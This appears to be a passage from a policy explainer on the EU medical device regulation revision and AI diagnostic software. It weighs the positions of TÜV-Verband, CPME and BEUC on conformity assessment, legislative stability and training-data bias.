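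TÜV-Verband opposes an exit. Some of the best-known notified bodies belong to TÜV groups, and their income depends on how many assessments the law requires. TÜV-Verband's aims for the revision, listed in *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026) in Germany's lobbying register, include patient safety, independent testing and keeping the renewal of certificates. A renewal may uncover a fault, but the notified body receives a fee either way.

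Doctors have less money at stake, though they may have to answer for a diagnosis that the software got wrong. CPME has proposed its own amendment to Article 4 and argues for more guidance to industry "without changing current frameworks", because EU legislation needs to be stable. Stability has some practical value, since a firm that has spent two years preparing for the AI Act would otherwise have to work out which parts of that work still count. BEUC's concern about biased results and poor training data is a reason to have written rules on both, but those rules could be in either the AI Act or product-safety law.

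TÜV-Verband also suggests reducing testing and costs for manufacturers that have demonstrated high quality and safety, rather than relaxing checks for everyone. This would direct assessors towards the firms most likely to make mistakes. But a start-up with its first X-ray program has no record to show, so it would pay more than its established competitors.
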